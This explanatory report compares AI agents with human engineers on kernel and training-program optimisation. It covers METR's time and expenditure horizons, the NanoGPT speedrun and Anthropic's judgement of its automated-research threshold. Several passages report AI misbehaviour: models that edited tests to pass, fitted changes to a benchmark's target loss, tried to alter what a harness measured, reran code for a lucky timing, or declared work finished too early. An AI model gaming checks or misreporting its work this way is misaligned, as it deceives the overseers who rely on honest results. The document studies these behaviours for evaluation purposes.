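When Hume wrote this account, people with unlimited time still had a substantial lead over Opus 4.5. RE-Bench had also found agents ahead at first and people ahead later a year earlier, but people caught up at a different point. Anthropic has since released several stronger models, so that lead is not good evidence about the strongest agents today.

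The public version of the test also attracted reward hacking. According to Mintlify, every first-day submission below 1,300 cycles was invalid because a language model had changed the tests to make the problem easier. Accepting those scores would have made the human lead look much smaller.

### METR's comparison of November 2026

METR reported on 20 November 2026 that newer public models usually match or beat the skilled humans it tested on its coding and optimisation tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). This is a clear change from RE-Bench, in which experts overtook the best agents when both had eight hours.

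Once a model beats everyone who tried a task, the human results show only that matching the model would take those people more hours than they spent. METR would need stronger engineers or longer attempts to find out how many more, and both are expensive.

Kinniment and colleagues also put the time horizon of the best public models at up to 27 hours on a set of new, harder tasks with checkable answers. A time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. The horizon summarises success on many tasks, while a human-hour equivalent converts one score on one task into hours of human work. So a model with a 27-hour horizon will not necessarily write a kernel that would take an engineer 27 hours to match.

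Hours also leave out what the work costs, and METR (2026) has proposed comparing agents with people by budget instead.

### Which human, and with what help?

Any estimate of human hours depends on who does the work. METR's testers were skilled professionals in fields such as software engineering and machine learning, but the top engineers at leading AI companies would probably be faster. In Anthropic's hiring test, more than half the applicants would have scored better in early 2025 by handing the whole problem to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the best applicant with two hours matched Opus 4.5. So the same 1,790-cycle solution is two hours of work for that applicant and perhaps several days for a typical one, who might never find the trick.

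The best human result is also harder to beat when more people are tested. If skill follows a normal distribution, the best of nine people will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 500 about 3. Beating everyone in a large pool of applicants is therefore much stronger evidence of skill than beating nine experts, provided the two groups are otherwise similar.

The number of hours also depends on how well the engineer knows the code. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the human times are for someone with little or no knowledge of the project. Hume observed that applicants typically spent half of the two hours reading and trying to understand the problem. An engineer who had written the code could have started optimising at once, and might have reached in one hour what an applicant reached in two. An agent result rated at two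 hours would then represent only about one hour of work for the team that owns the code.

Models also have a kind of familiarity with problems, from their training data. Hume tried to replace the test with one of the hardest kernel problems from his own work, which was to rearrange data in a TPU's registers without several accesses colliding in the same part of memory. Opus 4.5 first avoided the rearrangement in a way Hume had not thought of. After Hume ruled that out, the model solved the intended problem when given more time to think. Engineers have struggled with such collisions on many chips, so its training data probably contained many related solutions.

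Hume then wrote puzzles that use a tiny, very unusual instruction set. Opus 4.5 failed the first puzzle he gave it, and colleagues new to the puzzles could still beat the model. These puzzles became the new hiring test. An agent that saves an engineer days on a common kind of kernel may therefore save much less time on a new chip, where there is little earlier code to learn from.

The comparison also depends on the engineer's tools, and AI tools keep improving. The best human performer in Hume's two-hour test had used Claude 4 heavily, so that result reflects the work of both the person and the model. Anthropic does not specify in the two cards whether the marks for its kernel task assume an engineer working with or without AI help.

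METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned people to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Everyone had eight hours of active human time to speed up the same program for fine-tuning a model. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people using Opus 4.6 reached in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast.

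This was a pilot on a single task, so the exact factor may not hold elsewhere. But if similar gains apply to kernel work, a fixed estimate of the engineer hours needed for a speedup will gradually become outdated as models improve. A speedup that took an engineer eight hours with one model's help might take less than five with its successor's. Evaluators estimating how much labour an agent replaces therefore need to specify which tools the engineer would otherwise have used.

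Measured human times for long tasks are scarce because skilled people are expensive. METR (2026) had measured times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in its January 2026 update of the time-horizon tests. The times for the other 26 were estimated, as were those for Anthropic's kernel marks.

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (November 2026), ErnestScribbler calculated how far such uncertainty could shift METR's results. METR had averaged the times of only the people who succeeded at each task. Accounting for those who tried and failed raised the models' time horizons by 28 to 47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If Anthropic's 8-hour mark were equally uncertain, the true figure could be between about 3.5 and 18 hours.

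The trend in time horizons is much more reliable than the hours themselves. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis. An error that makes all the human times too long by the same factor raises every model's horizon by that factor, so it doesn't change the doubling time. However, METR may have used stronger people on the harder tasks. The error would then differ between short and long tasks and could distort the trend too. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

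## At what budget do human engineers still do better than agents?

Estimates in hours leave out much of what an agent's work costs, because an agent uses tokens and may also run thousands of experiments on rented GPUs. In July 2026, METR proposed a measure that counts all of this in dollars. The expenditure horizon is the budget at which an agent and a human achieve equal improvement on the same problem. Agents achieve more on smaller budgets, and humans achieve more on larger ones. METR's earlier break-even point for single kernels compared using an agent with leaving the code alone, rather than with human work.

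Comparing only hours can greatly understate the cost of experiments. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), two agents did about 10,000 training runs in two weeks, using about 14,000 H200 GPU-hours. Even at $2.50 an hour, the H100 price used earlier, that computing would cost $35,000.

For an invented example, suppose human engineers make a training program 1% faster for every $2,500 they spend. An agent finds its first improvements cheaply but levels off at 1.2%:

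| Budget | Human's speedup | Agent's speedup |
|---|---|---|
| $500 | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| $2,000 | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| $3,000 | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| $10,000 | 4% | 1.2% |

The agent's expenditure horizon stays at $3,000 no matter how much more the agent spends. If human progress cost $5,000 per 1% instead, the horizon would double to $6,000, even though the agent's gain would still be 1.2%. A longer horizon can therefore mean that the problem is harder for people, not that the agent achieved more.

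The two curves cross only because the agent's flattens sooner. RE-Bench showed this pattern, with agents ahead after two hours and human experts ahead after 32 hours. If an agent kept gaining 1% for every $1,000, people who needed $2,500 for the same gain would never catch up, and the agent would have no expenditure horizon. METR notes that if this were true across the main parts of AI research, that research would count as automated under many definitions.

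### The apple-picking model

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, explain why an agent might run out of improvements. They compare the possible improvements to apples on a tree. A person can reach every apple but picks slowly. A robot picks quickly and cheaply but can reach only the low ones. The share of apples left on the tree is:

share left = λ × e^(−r_H x_H − r_A x_A) + (1 − λ) × e^(−r_H x_H)

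Here λ is the share of apples within the agent's reach, x_H and x_A are the amounts spent on human and agent work, and r_H and r_A are the rates at which the human and the agent find unpicked apples per unit of spending. The first term covers the low apples, which both can pick, and the second covers the high ones, which only the human can pick.

Suppose 40% of the apples are low enough for the agent to reach, and the picking rates per $1,000 are 1 for the agent and 0.1 for the human. The agent picks 25% of all the apples with its first $1,000 and 9% with its second, and it can never pick more than 40%. The human picks only about 10% with the first $1,000 but catches up with the agent at about $5,100. With twice that budget, the human picks 64% of the apples while the agent is still at 40%, so running the agent a second time adds less than hiring a second person.

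The best time to switch from the agent to a human comes before the horizon, when another dollar spent on the agent would get fewer apples picked than a dollar spent on a human. In this example, that happens after about $1,800. By then the agent has picked a third of the apples, which would have cost about $4,100 in human work, so using the agent first saves about $2,300. METR calls this the cost saving and considers it a somewhat better measure of an agent's economic value than the horizon, but harder to estimate.

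The model also predicts that earlier agent work shortens the horizon, because it uses up the low apples. Earlier human work is predicted to leave the horizon unchanged, but this assumes that people pick low and high apples at the same rate. Engineers may look for the easy improvements first, which would leave less for an agent. Cunningham and Shetty acknowledge that people can direct their search, and say they don't know how much this would change the results.

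### What a 1% speedup costs a person

METR tried the method on the NanoGPT speedrun, in which contestants train a small language model to a fixed loss as fast as they can. It first needed the human cost, which nobody had recorded. It interviewed two prolific contributors, who estimated their hours on six records:

| Record | Speedup | Hours | Hours per 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | 0.7% | 25 | 36 |
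| 38 | 0.3% | 16 | 53 |
| 43 | 1.3% | 5 | 4 |
| 46 | 2.0% | 40 | 20 |
| 53 | 2.4% | 28 | 12 |
| 58 | 3.1% | 28 | 9 |
| All six | 9.8% | 142 | 14 |

The contributor who set Record 58 worked on it for about three days over Christmas and spent most of that time on ideas that failed, trying some 30 before finding one that worked.

METR then had Claude Opus 4.6 read the code changes and discussion behind each record and estimate how long one experienced engineer would have needed. The estimates averaged 10 hours per 1%. On the six records from the interviews, the model's total was 37% too low, so METR multiplied its estimates by 1.58, which gives about 16 hours per 1%. At $150 an hour, roughly a junior AI researcher's pay, that is $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500.

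The interviews and the model judge agree partly because METR used the interviews to correct the judge. The correction has a 95% interval of 1.07 to 2.62, and that uncertainty alone means the cost could be anywhere from about $1,600 to $3,900 per 1%. The judge could also be far off on single records. For record 46, it estimated about 7 hours, while the contributor reported 40.

The true cost could be higher still, because METR left out about 500 hours that one contributor spent over the year thinking and talking about ideas. Spread over that person's 18 records, this would add about 28 hours to each, more than the 24 hours that the six records took on average. METR also left out the work behind published papers that contributors drew on, and the time of people who tried but never set a record.

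METR did not count the contributors' GPU costs either, but these were small. The same person spent about $3,000 on computing for all 18 records, or less than $200 each, compared with about $3,600 in wages for 24 hours of work.

By this estimate, people put about 1,650 hours of work, worth roughly $250,000, into the speedrun between May 2024 and April 2026. Until about record 19, a 1% speedup cost only about $200, because contributors could bring in known techniques. After that, the cost stayed surprisingly steady while training time fell from 3 minutes to 1.5, so METR draws human progress as a straight line, though it doubts the line would hold over a much wider range.

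### Six runs from record 78

METR gave six models the code for record 78, which had trained in 85.56 seconds in March 2026. The models ranged from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Each worked alone for up to five days on four machines with eight H100s each, and could spend up to $10,000 on tokens and GPU time. METR told the agents to explore ideas with a few training runs and confirm the promising ones with eight. Agents often declare too early that they have finished, so the scaffold kept prompting them to continue.

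Agents had tried to cheat in earlier versions of the task, so METR kept the timer and the loss calculation in files the agent could not edit. METR also checked that each model was untrained when the clock started.

An agent that keeps its best-scoring solutions will keep some that scored well by luck, so METR reran each apparent improvement at least 40 times. The gains of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 disappeared, which gives both a horizon of $0. The other four models kept some of their gains and had horizons of $600 to $3,300. Opus 4.8 did best, with a final speedup of about 1.5%. GPT-5.5 had a speedup of about 1% and a horizon of $2,300. At METR's rate, people with $10,000 would have achieved a speedup of about 4%.

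Opus 4.8's horizon is equivalent to 22 hours of human work at $150 an hour. Cunningham and Shetty's guesses in the spring were very loose. They wrote that agents could contribute about a week of professional work to a problem like this, and elsewhere in the same paper they put it at about a month.

METR asked the speedrun's maintainer which of the two best models' ten changes were fit to merge into the official code. The maintainer accepted seven, but called only three good optimisations and the other four less general. The maintainer's favourite came from GPT-5.5, which had profiled its training logs and rewritten the data-loading code, for a gain of about 0.4%. Opus 4.8 cut about 60 training steps by giving more of the schedule to the last stage, which uses longer texts.

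The maintainer rejected changes that were tailored too closely to the exact target loss. For example, GPT-5.5 stopped updating part of the network once the loss was within about 0.001 of the target. METR regards such changes as a kind of reward hacking, though the maintainer considered some of the techniques reasonable.

The rejected changes accounted for a larger share of the speedup than of the ideas. Only about 60% of Opus 4.8's gain and 50% of GPT-5.5's was fit to merge, leaving speedups of about 0.9% and 0.5%. Human engineers could have achieved these for about $2,250 and $1,250, so the headline horizons are too high for anyone who wants code they can merge.

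### How much the horizon depends on the assumptions

In the invented example, doubling the human cost doubled the horizon. METR's own figures show that this works in only one direction:

| Human cost of a 1% speedup | Horizon of Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

As the assumed human cost of a 1% gain rises from $2,500 to $10,000, the horizons grow about as fast as the cost, and the agents' gain at the crossing hardly changes, going from 1.3% to 1.4% for Opus 4.8. But if people need only $1,000 per 1%, Opus 4.8's horizon is 27 times shorter and its gain at the crossing falls to 0.12%, because the agent worked too slowly to stay ahead of such cheap labour. The order of the two models also reverses. METR argues that the gain is fairly robust to errors in the human cost, but its figures support this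 only if the true cost isn't much below $2,500. The true cost is probably above that, because some hours weren't counted.

The set-up was inefficient because the agents had all 32 GPUs available the whole time, so experiments made up 70 to 90% of the cost of most runs. A $10,000 run could include $7,000 to $9,000 of experiments, while each contributor spent only about $3,000 to $4,000 on GPUs for all their records. One contributor told METR, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute," and contributors mostly tried ideas on a single GPU.

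METR expects a cheaper set-up to change the horizons little. At $2,500 per 1%, Opus 4.8's horizon would have risen only from $3,300 to $3,750 even if it had reached its full 1.5% at almost no cost. However, the newer models were still gaining a little with each doubling of their spending, so cheaper experiments might also have let them improve further for the same $10,000.

The method depends on improvements arriving fairly regularly. On the speedrun they do over many records, but the six records covered in the interviews ranged from 4 to 53 hours per 1% improvement. One lucky idea worth 1% could add as much as $2,500 to an agent's horizon, and one run per model is too few to tell how often that happens. If people made no progress on a problem for months and then had a breakthrough, even the line for human progress would be hard to draw.

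METR first started some agents from speedrun record 12, a five-minute program from November 2024. It discarded those runs because Opus 4.7 wrote that it would apply known speedrun improvements and named some from later records. When METR asked the models in the main test about records after 78, none could identify any.

A developer could also have trained its model on the speedrun itself, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has said whether it did. METR is inconsistent about the likely effect. In its list of limits, it says such training would make the horizon too short, but in its later discussion it says the training would make the agent look too good. The second effect seems more likely if the model has learned tricks that the starting code lacks.

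Record 78 already contained improvements from other agents, including some from Station, so the models had fewer easy ones left to find. Starting from an older record would avoid this, but the model would be more likely to have seen the later records. A similar contest for a small image classifier suggests that the effect can be large. According to the LessWrong post *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, neither Opus 4.8 nor GPT-5.5 could improve on a record set by the agent Hiverge.

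### Newer models

In that contest, Claude Fable beat Hiverge's record by 22%, as measured by the test harness. Fable was also the most persistent of the three models in trying to change what the harness measured. The result fits the apple-picking model, in which a stronger agent can reach apples that weaker ones could not. It also means a horizon measured for one generation of models is of little use for predicting the next generation's.

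The study covers only older models, not the later Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5, according to The Decoder's outside review, *METR introduces a new metric*. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* covers 153 later autonomous runs by 18 models, including some newer ones, on the speedrun's optimiser track, where the aim is to need fewer training steps. Fable 5 closed 81.7% of the gap between the starting code and the human record, Opus 4.8 closed 39.4% and GPT-5.5 closed 8.1%. The published step counts imply a gap of about 690 steps, so Fable 5 saved about 560 steps and GPT-5.5 about 56.

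If Fable 5 had a similar lead on the main track, its horizon would be well above $3,300. But faster data loading, GPT-5.5's best-liked change in METR's test, would not have improved the score on the optimiser track. That score is also a share of a gap in steps, so it doesn't show the budget at which people would have done better.

The agents had no internet access in these runs. Prime Intellect found large differences among the models in which experiments they chose, how carefully they ran them and how they interpreted noisy results. None of the models found a fundamentally new method, and the techniques that worked all resembled published ones.

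METR has since added constraints to the contest and made it a regular test, the Budget NanoGPT Speedrun. METR (2026) used it in September to evaluate Claude Opus 5.5 before its release. In its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) judged the model a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results, based mainly on its strong performance on this test and on information from Anthropic.

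Horizons may also become harder to measure as models improve. Kinniment and colleagues usually found that models already matched or beat the people tested. In those cases, only much longer human attempts could show whether people would eventually overtake the models.

*An apple picking model for AI R&D*, a forum post about Cunningham and Shetty's paper, argues that agents that still leave some research to people will show diminishing returns even if later agents that can do all of it would not. Today's flattening curves and a short horizon in 2026 are therefore weak evidence against much faster progress later.

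### People working with agents

METR's study compares people with agents that work alone, while much real research combines the two. The Decoder considers this perhaps the study's biggest limitation. A person who chooses the ideas and leaves the tuning to an agent might do better than either alone at every budget. If so, comparing that pair with an unaided engineer would be more useful to a company than knowing the agent's own horizon.

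Engineers could also do worse with AI help than without it, and METR points to its own earlier research in which people sometimes did. Its November pilot with Fable 5 and Opus 4.6 doesn't show whether AI help improved or hurt performance, because everyone in it had an AI model. METR could measure the full benefit by adding a group that does the same task without one.

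## How much faster does AI development get when kernels get faster?

A faster kernel speeds up only the part of a program that uses it. If that part takes a share f of the running time and becomes s times as fast, the speedup of the whole program is:

S = 1 / ((1 − f) + f / s)

This is Amdahl's law, from an argument the computer engineer Gene Amdahl made in 1967. The term 1 − f is the time that does not change, and f / s is the time the improved part now takes. The improvement saves f × (1 − 1/s) of the total time. Even if the improved part took no time, the program would be only 1 / (1 − f) times as fast.

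### AlphaEvolve and Gemini

Google DeepMind reported a real example in 2025. Its coding agent AlphaEvolve made a matrix multiplication kernel 23% faster, which cut the training time of Gemini, Google's main language model, by 1%. These two numbers are enough to work out the kernel's share of the training time:

0.01 = f × (1 − 1/1.23), so f = 0.01 / 0.187 = 0.053

The kernel therefore took about 5% of the time. The estimate is rough because the 1% is rounded. If the true saving was between 0.5% and 1.5%, the kernel's share was between about 3% and 8%.

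A 1% saving on a hypothetical $100 million training run is worth $1 million, but if the run takes 90 days, it finishes less than a day earlier. Further work on the same kernel would also save less each time. A second 23% improvement would save only 0.8% of the original time, and even if the kernel took no time at all, training would be only 1.06 times as fast.

### How much of a model's running time can new kernels reach?

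In their September 2026 study, Agarwal and colleagues measured f for whole models by profiling two language models, an image classifier (ResNet-50) and a recommender (DLRM), a type of model that picks adverts or videos for a user. They counted cuBLAS matrix multiplications, FlashAttention and NVIDIA's convolution kernels as already optimal. They counted softmax, normalisation, sums, element-by-element steps and table lookups as addressable, meaning a generated kernel might beat the existing one. Most of the remaining time went to overhead such as copying data.

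They also needed a realistic value for s. On 56 of KernelBench's Level 1 tasks, GPT-5.6 wrote correct kernels for 91%, and 22 of its kernels beat the fastest PyTorch version, including torch.compile, with a median speedup of 1.235×. The best open-weight model had only three such wins. Because recommenders spend their time on different operations, Agarwal and colleagues wrote 12 extra tasks for them. They got faster kernels for five, with a median speedup of 1.552×. Their projection for a whole model is:

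time saved = addressable share × share of tasks won × (1 − 1/median speedup)

For the recommender answering requests, this gives 0.582 × 0.417 × 0.356, or 8.6%. The last column below shows the overall speedup under Amdahl's law if all the addressable work took no time.

| Workload | Already optimal | Addressable | Projected time saved | Highest possible speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B (distilled from DeepSeek-R1), inference | 85.9% | 8.9% | 1.3% | 1.10× |
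| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, training | 64.4% | 16.1% | 2.4% | 1.19× |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, inference | 79.8% | 16.8% | 2.5% | 1.20× |
| DLRM, training | 32.5% | 41.9% | 6.2% | 1.72× |
| ResNet-50, inference | 36.8% | 46.1% | not given | 1.86× |
| ResNet-50, training | 29.0% | 55.3% | not given | 2.24× |
| DLRM, inference | 37.4% | 58.2% | 8.6% | 2.39× |

The projections for the language models are probably too high because they use the success rate and speedup from the recommender tasks. With the KernelBench figures, the projected savings fall to between 0.7% and 1.3%, which fits the "roughly 1%" in the paper's summary. The addressable share is smaller for the larger language model, so the companies with the biggest computing budgets may gain the least from this kind of kernel.

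Recommenders offer larger savings because the work an agent could speed up is concentrated. A single table-lookup kernel takes 37.4% of DLRM's inference time. In one of the extra tasks, PyTorch did eight separate lookups and then joined the results. The new kernel did all eight lookups and wrote the combined result directly, and it ran 6.9 times as fast. But this concentration also makes the projected 8.6% saving uncertain, because most of it would disappear if an agent failed to speed up the one large kernel.

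The optimiser step takes another 18.2% of the time in language-model training. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that this step must move 88 gigabytes, which should take 59 milliseconds at a realistic memory speed. They measured 56 milliseconds, so a better kernel for the same update would save little time. A different optimiser that needed fewer training steps could still save time, as Muon did in the NanoGPT speedrun.

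The study's weakest assumption is that nobody can improve the "already optimal" kernels. AlphaEvolve improved a matrix multiplication kernel, which the study would probably have classified as already optimal. A 5% gain across the tuned kernels in the 70-billion-parameter model would save 4.1% of its time, about three times the projected saving from all the addressable kernels. Small improvements to heavily tuned code can matter more than the large speedups that agents get on neglected operations.

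The percentages come from one type of GPU (the A100), with one batch size and input shape per workload. They are also projections, because Agarwal and colleagues did not put the kernels into the models and time them. In FastKernels, many of the winning kernels failed or slowed down when combined.

Companies have begun to build such systems for their own use. Databricks' *Achieving Extreme Efficiency through Specialized GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) describes a system in which agents write and validate kernels for inference, the running of trained models. Faster inference can also shorten training, because in reinforcement learning a model generates many answers before each weight update. But Amdahl's law still limits the overall speedup, which is why the much faster attention kernel in NVIDIA and Cursor's test barely shortened the wait for a model's first token.

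### From faster code to faster research

Faster kernels let a company run more experiments on the same chips. Agents can also speed up research by doing work that people used to do, including optimisation, and this effect could be much larger.

Amdahl's law limits this route too. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Human code review then became a bottleneck. Anthropic also says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures lines of code and not their quality.

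Suppose researchers once spent half their time coding and now code eight times as fast. If each project still needs the same amount of code, Amdahl's law gives:

S = 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/8) = 1.78

A July note published by METR (2026) argues for a higher figure. Its author, Thomas Kwa, points out that coding is only part of the job but uses a standard economic formula in which people can partly replace other work with more code, for example by testing an idea instead of debating it:

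researcher output = 8^0.5 = 2.83

The two formulas predict different amounts of code. If every project needed a fixed amount, researchers who once spent half their time coding could at most double their code output, because the other half of their work would not get faster. An eightfold rise suggests they are using code in new ways. But it does not show how useful the extra code is, and Kwa assumes that each line is worth as much as before. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's argument. One commenter on Kwa's post described testing more product ideas than before while finding good ones about as often.

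### Why speedup tasks dropped out of Anthropic's decision

Anthropic has to judge this kind of acceleration under its Responsible Scaling Policy, the rules that link its safety measures to what its models can do. A model reaches the threshold for automated research if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if automating research could dramatically speed up AI progress, for example by doubling its pace.

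Anthropic's kernel and training tasks could only help show that a model was below this threshold. Passing them was much weaker evidence than failing, because research also takes skills that the tasks do not test. Claude Mythos Preview had reached nearly all the passing scores by April 2026, so Anthropic published some of the results to compare models but did not use them in its decision.

Anthropic decided that Mythos Preview was below the threshold mainly because staff who used it every day did not find it close to replacing them, especially the senior ones. In a survey of 18 people, one thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. Four others gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on its scaffold.

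Optimisation work still played a small part as evidence of the model's weaknesses. One of the three example failures Anthropic published was the session in which the model reran identical code to get a lucky timing. In another, a user asked for a tutorial on adapting GPU optimisations to a different chip. The user found four factual errors, and the tutorial's main argument was irrelevant because the model had not checked which method the company's production models used. A speedup score would not reveal either problem if the final code was fast and correct.

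Such evidence is hard for outsiders to check. In a May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) had already criticised a similar staff survey for its sample size, its coarse questions and their framing. METR judged that the survey provided little evidence about overall risk. It also faulted the report for overlooking that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

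### A fourfold gain in productivity and less than twice the progress

Anthropic also asked technical staff how much more productive Mythos Preview made them than working without any AI. The geometric mean of their answers was about 4×. In a separate poll of 130 research staff in March, the median was also about 4×, though Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower.

Anthropic estimated that even if the 4× figure was accurate, overall progress was less than twice as fast. Researchers need computing power as well as time, because they have to test promising ideas at a larger scale before relying on them. A team that produces four times as many ideas cannot test them all properly on the same number of chips. Anthropic estimated that doubling the pace of progress this way would require a productivity gain roughly ten times as large.

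Anthropic did not publish its formula, but this statement allows a rough reconstruction. If progress grows as a fixed power of productivity, and a 40× gain doubles it, then:

40^ε = 2, so ε = 0.19, and 4^0.19 = 1.3

A fourfold productivity gain would then make progress about 1.3 times as fast, and Kwa's 2.83× would make it about 1.2 times as fast. With an exponent this low, even very large labour savings have a limited effect unless researchers also get more computing power or learn to use it better.

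Anthropic saw signs of faster progress in April. It combines the results of hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, into one capability index, and compares how fast the index rises in a recent period and an earlier one. The index rose between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast in the recent period, depending on where Anthropic divided the two. After interviewing the people involved, Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research done without much AI help. Staff had also credited Mythos Preview with several major research contributions, but these turned out to be smaller than they first seemed or, in some cases, to be the careful execution of a method a person had specified.

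The index also measures only past progress, so its rise up to Mythos Preview could reflect help from earlier models but not what Mythos Preview would add to the development of later ones.

### METR's assessment and the threshold

Seven months later, METR came to a different conclusion about more recent progress. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use, and interviewed about 15 employees.

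Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's capability index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave between 1.1 and 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. This could mean that Anthropic's earlier progress had looked slower than it was, or that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than other companies do.

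METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, while other factors had probably influenced the speed-up in late 2025. If AI accounts for 80% of a rise from 1 to 1.9, AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast. With the exponent reconstructed from Anthropic's April statement, that would require staff to be about 18 times as productive. So either productivity rose sharply after April, Anthropic had underestimated how much productivity matters, or METR's guess is too high. METR calls the 80% figure substantially uncertain.

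Outsiders cannot settle this question because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so to protect information that could help other developers move faster.

In August, Anthropic's risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), METR calculated 1.97 from the figures in the private version of the report. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either number. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the July models had already crossed the threshold, although most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

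On 10 November, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. The policy defines the doubling as making two years of progress at the earlier pace in one year, with AI plausibly responsible for a substantial part of it. Anthropic can meet this condition by observing such a doubling or by expecting one. It based its decision on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. A day earlier, it had said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not itself appear to meet the threshold.

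Speedup tasks had little visible influence on either judgement. METR's main published measure is an index of many benchmarks, so any one optimisation task would carry little weight. Anthropic cited no task scores for its November decision, and by September it had stopped running its automated research tests on new models. A speedup task may have contributed to the redacted evidence or to Anthropic's forecasts, but neither organisation has said so. The claim that progress has doubled therefore does not come from the 52× and 70× speedups on Anthropic's training task.

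### Is optimisation most of the work?

The speedup tasks could still be a good model of how AI research advances. Anthropic argues that breakthroughs such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, come years apart, and that most progress between them comes from scaling something up, finding what breaks, fixing it and trying again. An agent can do much of this work when the goal is clear, and optimising a training program is a small version of the same loop. METR's grading of the NanoGPT speedrun supports this view, since updates, tuning and adapted methods produced most of the speedup.

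Agents have also done well on a fixed metric outside optimisation. In April 2026, Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents the AI safety problem of using a weak model to supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% matched the weak model's own performance, and 100% matched a strong model trained on correct answers. Two researchers reached 23% in about a week. The agents reached 97% after 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to models of production size.

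These limits support the opposite reading, that the speed of AI development depends on choosing problems and judging results. The November update by Kinniment and colleagues at METR included tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Outside testers saw a similar weakness in Mythos Preview. It rediscovered four of the five main insights behind an unpublished machine-learning result, twice as many as Claude Opus 4.6, but it was poor at judging the quality of its own ideas and drew overconfident conclusions.

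Models' judgement may be improving too. Anthropic collected 129 moments when its researchers had taken a wrong turn, showed models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. A model given the outcome of each session rated Opus 4.5's suggestion above the researcher's 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview's 64%. This test favours the models because the researcher had made a mistake in every case. In 127 other cases where the researcher had made a strong choice, the models' suggestions were rated higher only about 20% of the time.

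Even if agents choose good experiments, someone has to pay for the chips to run them. Kernel optimisation eases this limit directly, but a 1% saving has about the same effect as 1% more chips. A better training method can save much more. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the recent acceleration. This is good evidence that chip supply alone does not determine the pace of progress. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

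Much of METR's evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, where the first reading is most likely to be correct. If judgement is the limit, models could keep improving quickly on such tasks while research that depends on choosing good questions speeds up much less. A benchmark index of mostly checkable tasks would be slow to show this gap.
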